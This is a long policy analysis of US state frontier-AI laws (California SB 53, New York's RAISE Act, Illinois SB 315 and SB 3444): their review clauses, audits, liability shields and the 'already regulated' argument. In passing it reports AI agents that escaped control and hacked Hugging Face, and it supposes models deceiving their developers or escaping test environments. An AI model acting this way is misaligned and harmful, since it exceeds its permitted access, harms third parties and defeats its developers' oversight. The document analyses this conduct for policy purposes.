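Knowing the companies' motives would not settle whether the laws are a ceiling, because companies don't vote on bills. A company might endorse a weak law to prevent a stronger one, but legislators might pass the stronger one anyway. Sincere support can also have unintended effects. If Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53 become law, it also helped create the text that Hochul used to weaken New York's bill.

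Some of the best evidence about motives is probably in private files. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft of the RAISE Act and another before he introduced it, and that some responded in great detail. Their comments would show which duties each company tried to remove and which it would accept. Wiener's contacts with industry are also undisclosed, so outsiders must judge the companies largely by their public statements.

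## Review and update clauses in the two laws

Both laws contain clauses that could make their rules stricter over time. California's mostly require reports to legislators, who don't have to act on them. New York's oversight office, DIGIT, can also write binding rules.

| Clause | Who acts | On what evidence | By when | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | | | | |
| Review of who and what the law covers | Department of Technology | Recent developments, other governments' thresholds, public comments | 1 January 2027, then yearly | Advice |
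| Summary of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports it has reviewed | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Information |
| Summary of whistleblower reports | Attorney General | Reports from protected employees | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Information |
| Acceptance of a federal reporting standard | Office of Emergency Services | Comparison of the federal and state standards | No deadline | Binding, for developers that choose it |
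| **New York** | | | | |
| Rulemaking | DIGIT | Its own judgement of what is needed | No deadline | Binding |
| Annual report | DIGIT | Incident reports and anything else it finds relevant | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Advice |
| Charges on large developers | Department of Financial Services | The cost of running the law | No date set | Binding |
| Acceptance of a federal reporting standard | DIGIT | Comparison of the federal and state standards | No deadline | Binding, for developers that choose it |

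### California's review of its definitions

The Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions in SB 53. According to AGORA's copy of the act, "frontier model" should fit models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should fit companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should fit well-resourced frontier developers.

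These definitions determine which companies and models the law covers. The review doesn't cover the companies' duties or the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the most trouble in the law's first year. SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, and Wiener now calls that a mistake, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The department could raise the problem anyway, but the act doesn't require it to.

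To change a definition, the legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it. SB 1047 would instead have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. That bill was vetoed, and California will get a report by that date instead of a binding rule.

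The review could also loosen the law. The department "shall align" its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it concluded that doing so would exclude models the act is meant to cover.

The act also directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company determine before training whether the law will apply. The last criterion favours a test based on computing power, because a company can estimate its use in advance but often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. A definition based on dangerous abilities would cover some models that the current one misses but give companies less certainty.

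For its first review, the department collected comments through an online form with a field for each definition. It would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026 and might publish them with the senders' names, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The deadline fell about a month before the Hugging Face attack, the most important incident of the year, so the comments can't reflect it. The department can still take the attack into account, since the act requires it to assess recent evidence. In August 2026, before the first report was due, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the public register of agency reports, listed due dates up to 2039 but no filed report.

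### The yearly summaries

The Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor a summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. The act does not expressly require either office to publish its summary or recommend anything.

The summaries must contain only "anonymized and aggregated information". Because the country has so few large developers, this could remove most of what a legislator would want to know. Suppose the office received three incident reports in a year, one of them about a model that had deceived its developer during an internal project. A description detailed enough to help someone draft a new rule might also identify the company. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From the summaries, legislators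 might learn the number and kind of incidents but little about their causes. The office is allowed to send them the individual reports but doesn't have to.

Legislators may see even less about models that companies use only internally. The annual summary need not cover the companies' regular assessments of risk from internal use, and the clause that lets officials forward reports to the legislature doesn't mention those assessments. Narayan argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that some of the most serious risks may arise before a model is released, because laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block high-risk cyber activity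 for testing.

New York's law expressly allows DIGIT to pass internal-use assessments to other government bodies. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Officials in those states would then see evidence their own laws don't require companies to provide, although the public still wouldn't see it.

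California's whistleblower summary has a different gap because it covers only reports from the safety staff whom SB 53 specially protects. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility for protection. Those amendments also narrowed the range of reports that the summary must cover. If an engineer on another team reports a danger under California's general whistleblower law, the Attorney General need not count the report. A low number in the first summary would therefore be weak evidence that employees had few concerns.

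The reporting system is running. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use assessments, and members of the public can report incidents. Officials therefore don't have to rely only on what companies tell them. But the act requires the office to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's, which it "may" do.

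### Accepting a federal reporting standard

California's option to accept a federal incident-reporting standard differs from preemption because the state decides whether to use it. To accept a standard, the Office of Emergency Services would first adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be at least equivalent to California's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If it later stops meeting these conditions, the office must revoke its regulation.

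A developer that wants to use the federal standard must declare its intent to the office. From then on, breaking the federal standard also violates California's law. Suppose a federal agency issued guidance in which it asked companies to report incidents within 48 hours, and California accepted it. A large developer that had opted in and then reported after five days could face a California penalty, even if the federal guidance was voluntary.

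The clause is a weak way for California to adopt stricter rules without a new statute, because developers choose whether to opt in. A company that preferred California's 15-day deadline could keep it. The clause does more to keep the state from accepting a weaker standard than to help it raise its own.

It could also reduce the evidence California receives. A federal standard can qualify even if it doesn't require companies to report to the state, and the annual summary covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If every developer switched to a federal channel, the summary could be nearly empty even while serious incidents were happening. New York's officials would not lose this evidence, because DIGIT would still receive copies.

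### What DIGIT may add

DIGIT can probably create new duties to report and publish information, but it can't set safety standards for models. This reading is based on two sentences in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act. The first lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Under the second, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose.

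Permission to "consider" a requirement is more convincingly read as permission to impose one, though a company might argue otherwise. An office doesn't need a statute's permission to think about something, and the sentence is in a section headed "Rulemaking authority". The sentence's examples also go beyond the duties the act spells out. They include information from after a critical safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and sending frameworks directly to the office. No court has ruled on the question, as the law isn't yet in force.

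The narrow definition of a critical safety incident may leave out an escape from a test environment. If the broader reading of DIGIT's power is right, DIGIT could require a separate report on such escapes, but in California the legislature would have to amend the statute. New York's Attorney General could probably enforce DIGIT's rule, because penalties apply when a large developer fails to transmit a document required under the act.

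But DIGIT could not use this power to require companies to prevent escapes, for example by isolating their test environments. That would be a rule about conduct, and the second sentence covers only reporting and publication. The first sentence doesn't authorize such a rule either, because the act contains no such duty for the office to implement.

DIGIT may also be able to get more information through the disclosure statement that large developers must file, which has to contain "all the information required by the office". Read broadly, this wording would let DIGIT ask for safety information as a condition of doing business. However, a court might limit the office to the kind of administrative details that the act goes on to list.

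In May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments, Gounardes introduced S. 10456, a further New York State Senate *Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bill would give DIGIT the power it lacks by requiring it to adopt minimum standards for companies' frameworks by 1 July 2028, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would have to consult developers, academics, civil society and the Attorney General, review the standards every year, and update them where necessary to reflect new science, technical advances and incidents.

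Under this bill, the state would decide what a framework had to achieve, so a company could no longer comply by following an undemanding one. The bill is also some evidence that its sponsor doubts DIGIT can already set such standards, though he may only have wanted to turn an optional power into a duty with a deadline.

### New York's annual report and its funding

DIGIT's first annual report is due a year after California's first summaries and will cover more. Besides anonymised incident data, it must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the act that the office recommends. Those recommendations can extend to the act's duties, whereas California's Department of Technology advises only on three definitions.

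The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two legislative committees, none of whom has to respond. DIGIT still has more power than an ordinary adviser because it could carry out some of its own recommendations. If it concluded that incident reports were not detailed enough, it could require more detail by regulation without waiting for the legislature.

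Large developers pay for this work in proportional shares. MultiState notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the RAISE Act had such a charge. The money makes the other clauses more credible, because reading the reports and drafting the rules takes staff, and political attention to AI may fade before the first annual report appears. The act does not explain how to calculate each company's share. The charge covers only the cost of administering the act, so it is unclear whether it could pay for broader research on AI risk.

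The office is still small, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. Two other bodies may add to its evidence. The Attorney General's new enforcement unit will develop policy proposals as well as pursue violations, according to EconoTimes. The Attorney General's office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reported. The portal partly makes up for the act's lack of whistleblower provisions, though it doesn't protect workers from being fired.

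Hochul has not waited for DIGIT's advice. In September, she said the state was looking at "kill switches" that would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) calls this a significant about-face for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act a year earlier. On 24 November, Hochul said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). DIGIT probably couldn't require a kill switch by regulation, because the requirement would concern how companies build and run their models, so Hochul would need the legislature to pass a law.

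### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose a start-up finishes training a model in February 2027 using 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in both states. The start-up has never trained a larger model, and its annual revenue is $100 million. Outside researchers then discover that the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Neither law applies to the model, however dangerous it is. Both would apply automatically if further training took its total training compute past 10^26 operations, but otherwise someone would have to change the law.

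In California, the full process would look like this:

1. The Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold or a different test in its next report, due by 1 January 2028.
2. A legislator introduces a bill, both houses pass it, and the governor signs it in the autumn of 2028.
3. The new definition takes effect on 1 January 2029, if the bill follows the same timetable as SB 53.

The model would then have been outside the law for almost two years. Legislators don't have to wait for the department and could save a year by passing a bill in 2027, but the review clause would then have played no part in the change.

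DIGIT couldn't solve the problem with a regulation either, because New York's threshold is in the statute and the act states that it applies only to frontier models. The office could recommend a change in its first report in January 2028. If the legislature passed one that June and it took as long to take effect as the RAISE Act, the new definition would apply from about January 2030.

If legislators lowered only the computing threshold, the start-up would still have just the lighter duties, because its revenue of $100 million is below the revenue threshold.

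The result would be slightly different if the company that made the model had also trained a frontier model. California's whistleblower provisions cover catastrophic risks from any of such a company's general-purpose models, including smaller ones. A safety researcher at the company could warn the Attorney General about the model with legal protection against retaliation. California also encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. New York's act has neither provision, so California's officials would be more likely than New York's to hear about the danger, though they couldn't require the company to do anything about the model under SB 53.

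California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is some of the clearest evidence in either statute that legislators did not regard their law as complete. However, a finding does not oblige anyone to act, and New York's legislators left this one out when they adapted California's text.

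### Whether disclosure leads to better rules

Supporters of SB 53 expect its disclosures to inform later laws. The Carnegie report of November 2026 presents this as the act's main purpose and says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The report also expresses hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy.

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, makes a similar argument from a different political position. It says the reporting rules are meant to give policymakers the information they need to refine their laws, and it praises SB 53 for allowing rules based on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

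People who want very different amounts of regulation can therefore agree to gather evidence first, but they may disagree about how much is enough. If legislators waited until a catastrophic risk was proven beyond doubt, the proof might come only from the catastrophe itself. Neither act specifies what finding should lead to a stricter rule, so opponents of new duties could argue for years that more data is needed.

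Critics can also object that officials mostly see what companies choose to look for, because companies report on their own risk assessments and a company that tests less has less to report. The Carnegie report describes the "trust but verify" approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies say. That description overstates SB 53, which gives no agency the power to inspect a laboratory or test a model. When Attorney General Bonta wanted more information about the Hugging Face attack, he issued a subpoena.

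The events of 2026 support both sides to some extent. Evidence of danger did change policy. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

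But all of this happened before the first report under SB 53's review clauses was due, and in response to an incident the act did not cover. The governors reacted to public alarm about AI agents that had escaped and hacked other companies. Confidential reports may have influenced them too, since the Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports to the governor, but there is no public sign of it. The review clauses may be more useful for risks that build up without a dramatic event, such as a gradual increase in models' ability to deceive their developers, because legislators would be less likely to learn about those from the news.

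The Carnegie report recommends that California collect better evidence. Its proposals include ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, building the state's capacity to evaluate models, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. The report also identifies choices that California faces early in implementing the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort reports by urgency.

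Contributors who have since changed jobs include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's expert group and is now at Anthropic; Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, who is now at OpenAI; and Michael Chen, who is now at the Office of Emergency Services. They worked on the report before moving, and its call for fuller incident reports would mean more work for the companies. Still, these connections are worth remembering when reading its recommendation to trust companies to design their own risk management.

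California's officials can make only some of these choices on their own. The Office of Emergency Services can decide how to sort incident reports, but only the legislature can change which companies SB 53 covers or widen the definition of an incident. No state agency can issue regulations on how detailed frameworks must be. The Attorney General could sue a company whose framework was too vague to comply with the law, and a court would then have to decide how much detail the law requires.

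## Legislative fatigue and the "already regulated" argument

Legislators would have to pass another bill to close most of the gaps in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither act forbids that, but a weak law can make a strong one harder to pass.

Legislators have limited time. California's session ends on 31 August, and in 2026 the legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on that day alone, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A bill that misses the deadline must wait another year. Even a successful bill usually takes effect only the following January, and a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote or emergency powers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Moses also cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California, so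 a campaign for one bill leaves few people for the next.

Sponsors also have reasons to move on. A senator who has called a law a landmark must admit that it fell short before asking colleagues to strengthen it. Those colleagues can already tell voters that they acted on AI, and they have their own bills on housing or wildfires. Legislative fatigue is the resulting reluctance to return to a subject.

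Once a transparency law passes, opponents of further regulation can argue that a new bill is unnecessary because the existing law covers the matter, or more mildly that the state should first see how the existing law works. The milder argument is harder to answer because good legislators do want evidence. But opponents can repeat it every year unless someone has specified how much evidence would be enough.

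### When a campaign is no longer worth its cost

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental policy. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model companies that voluntarily restrain themselves to keep consumers from seeking regulation. Political action is costly for consumers, so if companies do enough on their own, a law would add too little to justify campaigning for it.

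Suppose a strict AI rule is worth 10 to its advocates, and a campaign that is certain to succeed would take 6 in resources. They would gain a net 4, so they campaign. Now suppose the companies voluntarily adopt safeguards that give the advocates half of what they wanted. The strict rule would then add only 5, which is less than the campaign would take, so the advocates don't campaign.

The companies could have conceded slightly less, because any concession worth more than 4 would have reduced the remaining gain below 6. The advocates don't do badly in this example, since they get 5 without a campaign, which would have left them with 4. The losers are people who would have benefited from the strict rule without paying for the campaign, because they get half the protection.

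Companies have a reason to concede only if the threat is credible. If the campaign had a 50% chance of success, its expected gain would be 5, so the advocates would not start it and the companies would not need to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases when the threat of regulation increased, as measured by membership in conservation groups. This is evidence that companies respond to political threats, but it does not show that their response prevented a particular law.

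The AI companies' early safety frameworks resemble the voluntary concession in this model. SB 53 is different because it is a statute. A company can drop a voluntary promise once campaigners stop pressing it, but only the legislature can repeal a law. The law also binds competitors that conceded nothing. However, advocates have to campaign even for a weak law.

The most important difference is that a law changes how hard the next campaign will be. It may be harder because legislators are tired of the subject and opponents can call it settled. It may also be easier, because a new bill can reuse definitions that companies already work with and cite reports produced under the first law. The table continues the example with invented figures.

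| Situation | What the strict rule would still add | Cost of a campaign | Do advocates campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Voluntary concession worth 5 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Weak law worth 5 that makes the next campaign harder | 5 | 8 | No |
| Weak law worth 5 that makes the next campaign easier | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Weak law worth 5, after which a new danger doubles the strict rule's value to 20 | 15 | 8 | Yes |

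People who regard SB 53 as a floor expect the next campaign to cost 4, while those who regard it as a ceiling expect 8. The last row shows why the distinction may not matter after a serious incident. A concession large enough for the dangers of 2025 may be far too small for those of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A weak law may also be a result of strong opposition rather than a cause of later failures. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers companies publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Lyon suggests that governments may use these schemes as weak tools when political opposition has already made environmental taxes impossible, whereas earlier work had treated them as a way to prevent stricter regulation.

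His account fits California in 2025 fairly well, because Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill. The model of Maxwell and colleagues fits New York better, because the legislature there had already passed a strict bill when Hochul proposed California's text instead. Even in New York, though, California's weaker text was useful to Hochul, who already objected to the strict bill.

### How opponents have used the argument

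Lobbyists were making the "already regulated" argument before any state had a frontier AI law. In a May 2024 coalition letter against SB 1047, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and its allies wrote that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". That August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the bill "would duplicate the federal efforts" (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). But Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, though mainly for other reasons.

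Opponents outside industry also argue this way. In June 2026, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, opposed a California bill on AI and copyright in a letter with the heading "Federal Courts Are Already Addressing These Concerns". The courts were still considering the question. Opponents can evidently make the argument without an existing statute, so SB 53 did not create it, though a statute on the same subject makes it more convincing.

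The argument had more success against a bill on AI in the workplace. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. State agencies had just finished new regulations on automated decisions, and National Law Review reports that he wrote "we should assess the efficacy of these regulations" before passing new legislation. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, lists overlap with the privacy agency's new rules among Newsom's reasons for the veto.

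Those rules took effect on 1 January 2026. On 30 September, Newsom signed SB 947, a bill on the same subject with nearly the same name, which prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Nine months is a short time to assess regulations, so political demand probably mattered more than any assessment. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and, according to WilmerHale, complained that the bill's definitions were too broad. The "already regulated" argument may have delayed the workplace law by a year but did not prevent it.

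Newsom's decisions on children's chatbots parallel the choice between a weak and a strong AI law even more closely. In October 2025 he signed SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Newsday reported that hours later he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that he feared could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

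The weaker law, SB 243, became a floor within a year, although a critic could have called it a political ceiling when Newsom vetoed the stronger bill. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, Newsom promised to "build on the framework established by SB 243" in a bill the next year. In September 2026 he signed that bill, SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue the companies. The case is not fully comparable with frontier AI, because voters can picture harm to children more easily than a catastrophe that has not happened.

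The clearest use of the "already regulated" argument against a frontier AI bill in 2026 came in Illinois, where the legislature was considering SB 315, the bill with yearly audits. On 22 May, Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, wrote to State Senator Mary Edly-Allen that California and New York "have already enacted model-level AI laws" (CTA, 2026). Fabrizio urged Illinois to let those states implement their laws and to evaluate the results before moving forward.

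This was a reasonable request in principle, but it would have meant waiting until at least 2028 for New York's first annual report. Illinois legislators instead passed the bill in 2026 and delayed its audits until 2028, which let them act and still leave time for learning.

Other opponents of SB 315 relied mainly on a different objection. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for the trade association NetChoice that no recognised standards or certified auditors existed for the audits the bill required. This objection does not depend on another state having a law.

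In early June, two trade associations used other states' laws more subtly when they asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto SB 315. NetChoice (2026) warned that the bill "goes materially further" than the laws in California and New York, treating those laws as the norm and any addition as a departure. The CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) instead presented Virginia and Connecticut as models. Virginia had ordered a study of whether a system of independent AI auditors was feasible, and the association wanted Illinois to do the same before requiring audits.

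The bill's supporters also cited the existing laws. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the House, called it nearly the same as the California and New York measures, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). This comparison helped answer the complaint that Illinois was adding to a patchwork of state rules. Didech could present most of the bill as familiar, so the audits became the main point of dispute.

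Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* says the legislature "held firm" against a fierce technology lobby, but Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill. Their support makes Illinois a fairly easy test of whether a legislature can resist the "already regulated" argument. The argument might be more effective against a bill that every major developer opposed, or in a state that already had its own frontier AI law.

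### Little direct evidence of fatigue

There is little direct evidence of legislative fatigue in AI policy, and much of what happened in 2026 suggests the opposite. Besides the workplace and chatbot laws, Newsom signed changes that strengthen the California AI Transparency Act, an earlier law that helps people identify AI-generated material. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a law that requires companies selling synthetic DNA to verify their customers and check what they ship. This law addresses biological weapons, one of the dangers behind SB 53, but regulates suppliers of genetic material rather than AI developers.

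On 27 October, Assembly members held an oversight hearing on SB 53 and questioned executives about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. The hearing was an obvious opportunity for legislators to cite SB 53 as a reason not to regulate further. Instead, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

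The sponsors' actions are also inconsistent with the fatigue theory. Wiener has admitted a mistake in SB 53, and Gounardes has already introduced a bill to strengthen the RAISE Act.

None of this rules out fatigue. Bauer-Kahan has promised bills but has not yet passed them, and Gounardes needs many other legislators to agree with him. Fatigue is also hard to observe because it mostly leads legislators to decide privately not to write bills, and those decisions produce no veto messages or committee votes.

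The attack on Hugging Face makes California's renewed interest harder to interpret. It increased the pressure for stricter rules so much that legislators might have returned to the subject even if SB 53 had tired them of it. Illinois's audit requirement is better evidence because it passed before the attack. But Illinois legislators had less reason to be tired of the subject, since they had never passed a frontier AI law before.

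A better test may come after 2027. If California passes a large package of AI bills that year, opponents of the next bill can cite several recent statutes, and advocates will have spent much of their time and money. SB 53 was a small law that left obvious gaps, which may be one reason it produced so little fatigue.

### SB 3444 and a shield against lawsuits

A weak law can also limit what courts do. A clear example is Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 and OpenAI supported. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These were cases in which a frontier model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, by contributing to a weapon of mass destruction or by doing something that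 would be a crime if a human did it.

To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, publish a transparency report at release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would write its own protocol, which could be a high-level summary.

Suppose most careful developers test for a certain biological risk, but one company's protocol does not mention such tests and the company does not run them. Its model later helps someone release a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could argue that a reasonable company would have run the tests. Under SB 3444, the company could answer that it published a protocol and followed it, and the families would have to show that it acted recklessly or intentionally.

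Strangely, the protection would have applied only to the largest disasters. If the same pathogen had killed 50 people and injured nobody else, the harm would have fallen below the bill's threshold, so the families could still have sued for negligence.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set "the bar very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). She said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

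The bill was also directly connected to the California and New York laws, because it would have treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. Read literally, this could have let a company that followed SB 53 claim protection from lawsuits in Illinois without writing a new document, even though SB 53 itself gives no such protection. Compliance with California's floor could therefore have set a ceiling on liability in Illinois.

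The act accepted two other substitutes for companies that already had a similar protocol: the European Union's rules and an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's Lehane had asked Newsom to accept the same two routes in August 2025. The whole act would have lapsed if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI initially said the bill would reduce serious risks while allowing people and businesses to use the technology.

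In May, OpenAI changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony in which company representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for an endorsement. By then, OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315.

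The text of SB 3444 makes this explanation hard to accept in full. The bill made publication a condition for protection from lawsuits, not a requirement for developers, so without that protection there would have been very little left to support. OpenAI may have cared mostly about the clauses on federal and European rules, which matched its earlier proposals, but those clauses were also ways to qualify for the protection.

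The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the bill was still in committee when the deadline passed on 22 May and then went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee. Its failure shows that legislators were unwilling to trade liability for disclosure, at least on these terms. The bill is also evidence that a major developer was, for a time, willing to support that trade in public.

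### A privacy law and a food-labelling law

First state laws in other fields have turned out differently from one another. In 2018, California legislators quickly passed the California Consumer Privacy Act as a concession to Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer who had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot. In return, he withdrew the measure. The act gave people the right to see the personal data that businesses hold about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale.

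In the model's terms, the concession deterred the campaign for only two years. Mactaggart returned with Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020. It amended the privacy act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce regulations, according to a California Legislature analysis. It also let legislators amend the law by an ordinary vote only if the changes furthered its purpose, which made the new standard hard to lower. Legislators have kept adding to it. In 2026 they extended the right to deletion to data that a business obtained from someone other than the consumer, WilmerHale notes.

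But the privacy law also led to an "already regulated" argument. Legislators and voters had expanded the law, and Proposition 24 created an agency that wrote rules on automated decisions. Newsom cited those rules when he vetoed the workplace bill in 2025, so the earlier expansion became a reason, for a year, not to regulate further.

Vermont's food-labelling law, by contrast, led to a federal law that overrode it. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food from 1 July 2016. Food companies sell the same packages across the country, so a small state's rule could change labels everywhere, and the companies turned to Congress. Before the end of July, President Obama signed a law that created a national disclosure standard and prohibited states from keeping different labelling rules for such food. Companies could meet the federal standard with a code that shoppers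 scan with a phone, whereas Vermont had required plain words on the package.

The federal law extended disclosure to states that had never required it. Supporters of a national standard could call that progress, since most Americans lived in states without such a rule. But the law also stopped Vermont from demanding anything clearer, which set a legal ceiling below Vermont's own law.

Legislative fatigue explains neither outcome. In California, a rich sponsor could pay for another campaign, and the ballot let him go around the legislature. Congress did not intervene with a weaker national privacy law. In Vermont, legislators' continued willingness to act made no difference, because the companies had persuaded the federal government to take the decision away from them.

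Frontier AI developers, like food companies facing state labeling laws, have a reason to seek help from Congress, because they offer the same models across the country and have long said they would prefer a single federal standard. California's voters could still strengthen SB 53 through another ballot measure if someone paid for the campaign. New York has no citizens' initiative, so advocates there would need the legislature and the governor to agree on any limit on the models themselves.

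## Later state laws that went further: Illinois's audits and California's auditor rules

Two states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, set rules for auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. All three laws help outsiders check what AI companies say about themselves, but none limits how dangerous a model may be.

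### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, which it defines in the same way as California and New York, to retain a third party each year for an independent audit. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

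These rules leave room for conflicts of interest. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The act doesn't require companies to change auditors, and it doesn't bar an auditor's staff from later joining a company they audited. The auditor must, however, disclose any conflicts its staff have.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may restrict note-taking, require confidentiality and insist that the auditor read the materials on its premises. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might need the company's consent.

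The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied. The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. The company itself decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets and national security. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. Officials may therefore see no more than the public does, unless the Attorney General obtains the full text in an investigation.

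A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The act sets no penalty for an unfavourable report, though the Attorney General could use one as evidence that the company violated its own framework. The act also sets no deadline for the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

### What the auditor judges

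The auditor judges whether a company follows its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The bill describes an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires companies to publish a framework on ten topics, follow it, report on new models and avoid false statements.

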